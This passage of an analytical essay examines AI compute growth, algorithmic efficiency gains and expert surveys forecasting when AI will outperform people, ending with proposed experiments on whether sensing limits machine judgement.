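Gains from racks had not run out by November 2026 either. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the 8-bit arithmetic speed of its chips grew only 2.6-fold. The difference must have come from something other than arithmetic, such as faster memory, better links between chips or better software. This supports Dettmers's view that moving data is what matters, but it also shows that engineers were still getting much better at it. His deadline for these gains to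 end is 2027, so it is too early to judge that claim.

Models have kept improving meaningfully since Google's Gemini, which he also suggested might signal a plateau. On four of Jaffe and Sherburn's AI research problems, Claude Opus 5.0, a 2026 model, used compute about eight times as efficiently as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Radar Digital reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates that text prediction by OpenAI's models has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Improvement on broader measures of ability sped up much less, and researchers disagree on why.

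### Extending a trend line

Forecasts of future compute usually start from estimates of past training runs. Researchers can estimate a run's compute from the model, at about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers can also use the number of chips, their speed, and how long they ran. Ten thousand H100s running for 35 days at 20 percent of full speed perform about the same total. When the two methods agree, the estimate is probably sound, but companies often keep the necessary numbers secret.

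The next step is to plot the logarithm of compute against time and fit a straight line, because steady exponential growth looks straight on such a plot. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power was equivalent to 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The base-10 logarithms are 5.00, 5.60 and 6.23. The best-fitting line rises by about 0.615 a year, and 10 to the power of 0.615 is 4.1, so computing power grew roughly fourfold each year. If the line continues, OpenAI will have nearly 120 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, six times as many as all the world's chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

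Almost any kind of smooth curve can be fitted to three points, so that forecast is not very reliable. Longer series are safer but have their own problems. The table gives recent growth rates from Epoch AI, with my conversions between yearly growth and doubling time.

| What is growing | Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 months | 64 to 125 times |
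| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 6 months | 64 times |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months | 35 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months | 16 times |
| Computing power per dollar of chips | 1.3 times | 32 months | 2.2 times |

The training figure is the least certain because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. The table also supports part of Dettmers's argument. Better chips contribute only a factor of 1.3 a year, so most of the growth comes from buying more chips and using a larger share of them for the biggest runs, and neither can continue for ever.

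### Money, power and parts

The leading companies have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the world total.

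Producing chips that much faster would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Even with better chips, continued fourfold growth in computing would require that spending to more than double each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. The newsletter concludes that this could happen only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not predict that growth will stop suddenly, because companies would still add chips every year even if their budgets stayed flat.

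Money has not run short yet. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Buyers have been competing for chips. Better hardware would be expected to lower the hourly price of a GPU, but demand raised it by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May.

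Electricity sets a firmer limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. At that pace they would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI itself expects slower growth. Epoch AI reports that the company forecasts a little over ten gigawatts in 2027, which is already below that pace. More efficient chips do more computing with the same electricity, but the gains are not enough to keep the old trend going for long.

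Memory and packaging can also limit the supply of AI chips. A finished chip needs a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined on a common base in a step called advanced packaging. Processors cannot ship if memory or packaging capacity is scarce, and new factories take years to build. Dettmers regards better memory and packaging as almost the only ways left to improve chips, and doubts that even a superintelligence could speed up their development and testing. Still, output grew in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because the newer chips were also faster.

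### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures AI ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a human would take. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months.

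Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. The algorithms, in turn, improve through experiments, which also need compute. In symbols, with Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, A for the multiplier from better algorithms and E for the compute used in experiments:

log Y = constant + 0.454 × (log A + log C)

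growth rate of A = 0.95 × growth rate of E

By the first equation, ten times the compute with unchanged algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If training and experimental compute both quadruple each year, the two equations together imply that the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, as it had been doing. If both only double each year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of ability because slower growth in experimental compute also slows algorithmic progress.

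Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. The slowdown would delay the point at which models complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

To test the first equation, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. Time horizon rose with compute at about the expected steady rate, and a single slope explained around 90 percent of the variation. But the test covered only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

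Whitfill and colleagues also assume that ability grew at a constant rate. But Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster later that year. This happened around when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. If compute growth did not speed up to match, ability depends less tightly on compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

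A bigger weakness is the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit how fast algorithms improve. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of ability by about 45 percent instead of 50. But AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones, and the main model leaves out that possibility by design. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. METR investigated how far this had already gone at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

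### Getting more from the same chips

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to explain a natural way for a company to measure algorithmic progress. In 2025, the company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company knows from smaller runs how the 2025 methods improve with compute, and it calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The new methods therefore made training about 3.3 times as efficient.

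Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that such gains come to about sixfold a year. To compare old models with new ones, they put models that had taken different tests on a common scale. After three years at that rate, a developer with no additional hardware could do as much as if it had 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the compute. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would shrink to about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 13 hours instead of 116 days on 10,000 H100s at full speed.

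Individual models show the effect, though less precisely. Meta's Llama 3-8B, released in April 2024, scores 117 on Epoch AI's index. Falcon-180B, released seven months earlier with more than 20 times as many parameters, scores 111. Meta trained its smaller model on much more text, so the training compute was only about five times lower. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so Llama 3-8B may not be better, but even equal performance would mean a large reduction in the compute needed.

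Estimates of the yearly rate vary a lot. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold, which comes to 43 times the compute after three years instead of 216. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains inside companies, which would come to 1,000 times. He also cautions that the worked example may overstate progress, because it assumes that hardware stands still and some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. A method might save 10 percent of the compute in a small run and 75 percent in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, developers would miss the extra savings from using such methods at larger scales. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods are 3.3 times as efficient at the new scale but only 2.5 times at the old one. He thinks the correction is probably small when companies measure progress every few months.

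Dettmers expects these gains to shrink too, because most new ideas in a field refine old ones. He considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, close to physically optimal. Yet his own work shows that large gains can remain. In 2024, he worked with an 8-billion-parameter language model that could fix almost none of the software bugs in a standard test. It kept getting function names slightly wrong. Adding a search for the nearest real name raised its score to 7 percent, and closing a tag that it often left open raised it to 14 percent. Similar changes brought it to 24 percent, compared with 25 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time. He also says that the small Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai reached the frontier without many resources. If so, a hardware shortage is a weak reason to expect AI to stall.

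### How much compute the 2026 models used

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much progress came from larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He credits algorithmic progress for most of the recent growth in ability and says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. If other companies' runs were also smaller than people assumed, the trend line for training compute is too steep.

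The figure covers later training as well as the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. This matters because later training now contributes so much to a model's ability. Radar Digital lists Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 had much more training in reasoning and scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

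A reply to backslashN points out that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that one of them used about three times that amount. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending fits that view, since it grew about fourfold a year while most training runs stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Much of the additional compute must have gone to serving customers and running experiments. The figures are therefore consistent with Whitfill and colleagues' view that experiments drive better algorithms, but much harder to reconcile with the idea that AI cannot improve without ever larger training runs.

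### Would the gains carry over to sensory data?

Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate comes from models that mostly read and write text. Someone who thinks superhuman judgement needs rich sensory experience could accept that rate and still doubt that the compute needed to learn from video or touch will fall as fast.

Some of the gains should carry over easily to video models, which use many of the same designs as language models and run on the same chips. Shorter number formats and better training software help both. Progress with long texts may help even more. A standard transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Ten seconds of high-definition video, cut into patches 16 pixels square, has 2.4 million patches, and comparing them all takes trillions of operations for each layer of the network. Epoch AI measured how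 long four models took to begin answering as their input grew. The delay rose with the square of the length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Delay is only a rough guide to compute, and Anthropic may use more chips for long inputs. But if its models do use less compute, the transformer was further from optimal than Dettmers thought, and video would benefit more than text.

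Other gains depend on features of text. Developers filter written data for quality and use strong models to write more of it. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check answers immediately, as in mathematics or code. A computer can run a thousand tests of a program in a few minutes, but a robot needs about 17 hours to practise a one-minute chore a thousand times, and someone has to reset the objects between attempts. Simulation speeds this up, but simulated contact is unreliable. Better algorithms can reduce how many recordings a learner needs, but they cannot supply facts that no sensor recorded. BabyZWM matched a much more data-hungry model on a simple physics test with less than a thousandth of the video, which suggests that better algorithms could greatly reduce the data needed. This is only one result, however, and nobody has measured a yearly rate of improvement for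 video as Ho and colleagues did for text.

How much the growth rate matters depends on how much more compute is needed. Suppose training a machine with good physical judgement would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, a hundred times as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The table shows how long developers would need to close that gap under different assumptions, using growth in chip sales as a rough guide to how fast training budgets can grow.

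| What improves | Combined gain a year | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, at a fixed budget | 1.3 times | 17.6 |
| Total compute at its recent pace | 2.5 times | 5.0 |
| Total compute, and video methods at twofold a year | 5 times | 2.9 |
| Total compute, and video methods at sixfold a year | 15 times | 1.7 |

A long delay therefore requires spending to level off and methods for learning from video to stop improving at about the same time. Spending may well level off around 2030, for the reasons Epoch AI gives. The methods look much less likely to stop improving, because researchers have worked on them for less time, and with far less money, than on methods for learning from text.

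## When do experts expect AI to outperform people?

Computing trends give no strong reason to expect a long delay before about 2030, yet AI researchers often say in surveys that machines that do everything better than people are decades away. Those dates alone don't show that sensing or compute is the limit, because researchers can give the same date for different reasons. One may say 2050 because touch sensors are poor, and another because they think AI still lacks some basic idea. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

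### One survey, two dates

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group offered each of them $50, and 2,778 people, 15 percent of those it reached, answered at least one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

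One group forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That forecast reached 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent only in 2116.

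These dates are in the wrong order. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the survey's date for it is 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have held much the same views.

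*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published the raw survey answers. The table shows the median answers.

| What the survey asked for | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
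| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point out that the questions differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Only the occupation group first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. That seems to me the most likely explanation, but the survey can't confirm it because everyone who gave a date for all occupations had answered these earlier questions.

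The form of the answer mattered too. Half of each group gave years for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set years. For HLMI, the first half's forecast reached 50 percent in 17 years and the second half's in 34. A 2023 study of the risk that AI causes human extinction found an even larger effect. Members of the public gave a median of 5 percent when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples such as being struck by lightning.

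The date of 2116 is partly a midpoint between two camps. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If one person is sure that full automation will arrive by 2100 and another is sure that it won't, the average is 50 percent, which neither of them believes. Adamczewski found nearly this pattern in the occupation group, whose curves for 2080 and 2100 included many close to zero and many close to 100 percent.

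Adamczewski suggests treating the two questions as versions of one and using the median instead of the mean, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. A single combined forecast would at least make it harder to pick the more convenient date. Among 20 academic works that cited the survey, he found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier HLMI date, and one gave both.

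These numbers record what researchers thought in October 2023. The HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, over the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran another round in 2024. In *FAQ*, her defence of the survey's methods, she says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The 2047 date is not a good estimate even of what the same researchers would say in December 2026.

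When the occupation group named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and sport with 39. Apart from healthcare, few of these jobs depend on manual skill. Respondents also expected AI research to be automated later than surgery, the reverse of Erdil's prediction from Moravec's paradox. These AI researchers may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate, since most people know the difficulties of their own job better than those of other people's. Either way, the late date they gave for full automation does not show that they expected robots' lack of a sense of touch to delay it.

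### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recent opinion comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the ForecastBench contest. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has answered regular rounds of questions since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

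The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined AGI as an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

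The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that AGI does arrive this century gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

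LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so a machine could meet it without being able to pick up a cup. Brooks's argument about touch is therefore almost irrelevant to the 2050 date, except where a desk job needs knowledge that people get only by handling things. HLMI covers every task, including wiring a house, and requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. It should take longer than LEAP's AGI, yet researchers in 2023 gave it an even chance by 2047, about a decade before LEAP's overall midpoint. Subtracting one date from the other doesn't show how many years physical skill adds, because differences in wording and in who answered evidently have a larger effect.

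### Obstacles and robots

In its eighth wave, LEAP also asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary does not include their answers, so it does not show how often they named hardware, data or the lack of a body.

The AI Impacts survey offers indirect evidence on compute. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, training data, funding, better algorithms and the fall in the cost of computing. They thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most. Many of them would presumably take a hardware slowdown seriously, as Dettmers does. But the question was about the past, and so many people answered exactly 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood it.

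In LEAP's early waves, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent at the end of 2024. To reach that level, their share would have to double about once a year for six years. The public expected 12 percent. Driving requires good vision and quick reactions but almost no touch, so the forecast reflects experts' confidence in cameras and software more than in robot hands.

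Forecasts about robots' manual skills come mostly from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. In October 2025, its forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) covers a harder chore, changing a baby's nappy safely and without help, and had an estimate of July 2041. The nine-year difference fits the view that delicate contact is hard, but it may also reflect the greater harm a mistake could do to a baby. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had an estimate of August 2030. The groups were small, with 53 forecasters for the household robot, 18 for the nappy and 19 for the computer.

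The household estimate is a few years earlier than Brooks's for profitable humanoids (some time after 2035) and far earlier than LEAP's for mental work (2050). If both the household and LEAP estimates were right, robots would be doing housework well before AI could outperform nine out of ten professionals at every desk job. That is possible, since doing housework is a much lower standard, but if sensing were the main obstacle, one would expect AI to master the desk jobs first.

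### How accurate have the forecasts been?

LEAP's questions have clear deadlines, so some of its forecasts can already be compared with what happened. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered a question about the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The panel gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2030 (AIgazine, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*), and a 60 percent chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's 2025 white paper). In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems.

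The panel gave the event a 20 percent chance of happening by the end of 2030, so one surprise does not prove that the panel was badly wrong. But the early timing makes the forecast look worse, because spreading that 20 percent evenly from the survey to the end of 2030 would put only about 5 percent before the end of November 2026. The 2030 forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25 (lower is better). The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance by 2040 at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

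Researchers in the AI Impacts survey were, if anything, less accurate. They expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem around the middle of the century, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. But their question was stricter, because the AI had to work without further human input.

Within weeks, a new model had passed or nearly reached the panel's year-end forecasts for time horizons. When the eighth wave opened in April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was about 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

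For 2026, the experts seem to have extended the long-run trend of doubling about every seven months, which would take the horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. The next model exceeded that trend. The experts were much more cautious about later years. At the same pace, the horizon would pass eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, though possibly less than 80 percent of the time.

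Other forecasts have been too early. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That forecast was wrong, at least if intelligence includes recognizing physically impossible events in video, such as an object vanishing. Researchers gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both surveys. Their dates also moved later for truck driving, retail sales and surgery, but earlier for AI research. A later date doesn't prove the earlier forecast wrong, and four occupations are very few, but the split is consistent with physical work proving harder than it had looked.

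However, progress in physical work hasn't always been slower than forecast. The 2023 respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2033 a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. In April 2026, a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record. The distance is different, but the survey's milestone must be close.

The panel most clearly underestimated AI progress in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer and the work requires no sight or touch. Those underestimates are a reason to move the forecast dates for mental work earlier, but they provide little evidence about when robots will be skilled at manual work.

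Experts seem to know more about AI's future than other people. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and both men accepted the correction. In LEAP's first three waves, the public expected less progress than experts did on 71 percent of the forecasts. The public's median date for eight-hour software tasks was 2037, which already looks much too late.

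### A question about other people's answers

LEAP's most quoted early result was wrong as first published. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, so the 23 percent was a predicted vote share, not a probability. Similarly, someone who expects Smith to win an election with 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that Smith will win, rather than 55 percent sure.

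Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through its effects. Even a question about the chance that the panel will choose "rapid" differs from one about the chance of rapid progress, because the panel can be mistaken. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely. They also think the panel would recognise it 90 percent of the time, and would wrongly see it 20 percent of the time if it had not happened. They should then put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at:

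0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36 percent

At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question, and the institute corrected the question's wording. It defended asking about the panel's future opinion, saying that this gives it something definite to score in 2030. It also argued that the report's main findings did not depend on this one question. Both points are fair, but it is now unclear what the 23 percent means.

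The eighth wave's AGI question is also about the panel's future opinion, but respondents give a probability, so the remaining distortion is probably small. Someone who thinks AGI is 80 percent likely this century, and that the panel has a 10 percent chance of being wrong whether or not AGI arrives, should answer 74 percent.

Bouchard's original complaint, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, was about the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional human guidance. No scenario fitted a panellist who expected brilliant software but useless robots. Panellists were told to pick the best overall match, but averaging such different abilities hides the gap between software and robots, which is what the sensing argument is about. A co-author of the report replied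 that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, so the panel also disagreed about the starting point.

### Why laboratory leaders expect AGI sooner

The heads of AI companies give much earlier dates than the panel. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, in perhaps five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), which moved his earliest date from about 2030 to 2028. In November 2026, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The LEAP medians imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039.

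Part of this gap comes from definitions. Legg calls an AI "minimal" if it can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, a much lower bar than outperforming 90 percent of professionals in every desk job. Hassabis's definition is closer to LEAP's but has no cost limit.

Another part is probably a selection effect, which occurs when people's beliefs influence whether they join a group. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within five years, and half of them join companies that are trying to build it, along with a tenth of the other 900. The companies then employ 50 believers and 90 others, so 36 percent of their researchers expect AGI within five years, compared with 10 percent of the whole field, even though nobody has changed their mind or exaggerated. The effect is likely to be even stronger among the companies' founders, since few people would spend their careers on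 something they thought was 50 years away.

Leaders also have a motive to exaggerate, because bold forecasts attract investors and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist on the marketing motives behind the grandest claims about AI. But leaders also see unreleased models and internal results months before the panel does. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. Its head, Dario Amodei, looks closer to the truth on mathematics than the median panellist does.

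Selection can also push forecasts later, and it affects surveys as well as companies. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited. People who had studied in Asia were 84 percent as likely, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, so an unbiased sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and just 7.6 percent of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the results. Interviewers sometimes select on purpose. When the UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied barriers to AGI, it mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models will be enough. That is reasonable for studying the near future, but it leaves out most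 people who agree with LeCun.

Working in the industry does not by itself seem to lead people to predict early dates. LEAP compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the results are limited evidence about the people closest to the newest models.

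Few of the leaders' forecasts depend on robots. Hassabis and Legg are talking about cognitive abilities, so their forecasts could come true even if machines still couldn't button a shirt. Musk went much further in August 2025, when he agreed with a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. That would require companies to solve robots' problems with touch, reliability and unfamiliar homes within about four years, and then build enough robots to do the world's manual work.

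## What tests would settle the question?

An experiment, unlike a survey, can show whether sensing or compute is the obstacle, if both sides agree beforehand which results would count against each. Each premise of the argument implies a prediction that could turn out false.

| Premise | Study | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts' intuition comes from rich experience | Teach novices a judgement, half with full sensory detail and slow feedback, half with a bare list of cues and quick feedback | The group with full detail judges better | The group with quick feedback judges better |
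| 2. That experience carries far more data than AI systems receive | Compare the compressed size of a child's sensory input with that of a model's training data | The child's data is much larger | The sizes are similar, or the model's data is larger |
| 3. The missing detail matters | Train matched models on fine and coarse input, with more and more examples | The coarse version levels off below the best experts | The coarse version catches up with them |
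| 4. We lack the necessary sensors and compute | Let experts work through the machine's sensors, and separately give the machine more compute | The experts fail too, or the machine needs more compute than anyone has | The experts succeed, and affordable compute is enough |
| 5. They will not arrive soon | Publish dated forecasts with agreed criteria | The dates pass without them | They arrive early |

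### The same poor picture for people and machines

Suppose a machine reads X-rays less accurately than a radiologist does, and its low-resolution scans may be to blame. Researchers can test this by giving the radiologist the same scans. If the radiologist's accuracy drops to the machine's level, the scans were probably the problem. If the radiologist still does better, the scans contain information that the machine isn't using. Researchers can also degrade the scans in steps and plot how fast the machine and the radiologist lose accuracy. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) summarised such curves by the signal strength at which accuracy fell to 50 percent.

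*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports 82,880 human judgements of pictures with twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, noise and rotation. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or bicycle. Three well-known networks classified the same pictures. They did about as well as people when only the colours changed, but worse on all the other distortions. The networks' failures therefore didn't come from a lack of detail in the pictures.

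Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people at that kind, but the benefit was narrow. A network trained on pictures with random black and white dots did no better than chance on pictures with grey speckle, even though the two look much the same to a person.

Three years later the gap had mostly closed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. Every model received pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so sharper input cannot explain the improvement. Larger training sets helped most, growing from about a million pictures to as many as 940 million. The models still made mistakes on different pictures than people did.

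More training data may have helped simply because large collections of web pictures include blurred and noisy ones, so the newer models had already trained on distortions like those in the test. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses six invented distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture out of tiles that are themselves pictures. In 11,400 trials with 19 people, the best models generally matched or beat the best person, but people still did better at the strongest setting of a distortion that cut the picture into bent vertical lines.

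Li and colleagues also tested how much information a distortion leaves behind by retraining one model on the distorted pictures. Its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2 to 93.6 percent. A perfect judge would do at least as well, so at least 42 of the original 49 percentage points of error came from the model and not from lost detail. The same check would be useful wherever someone blames a sensor for a model's errors.

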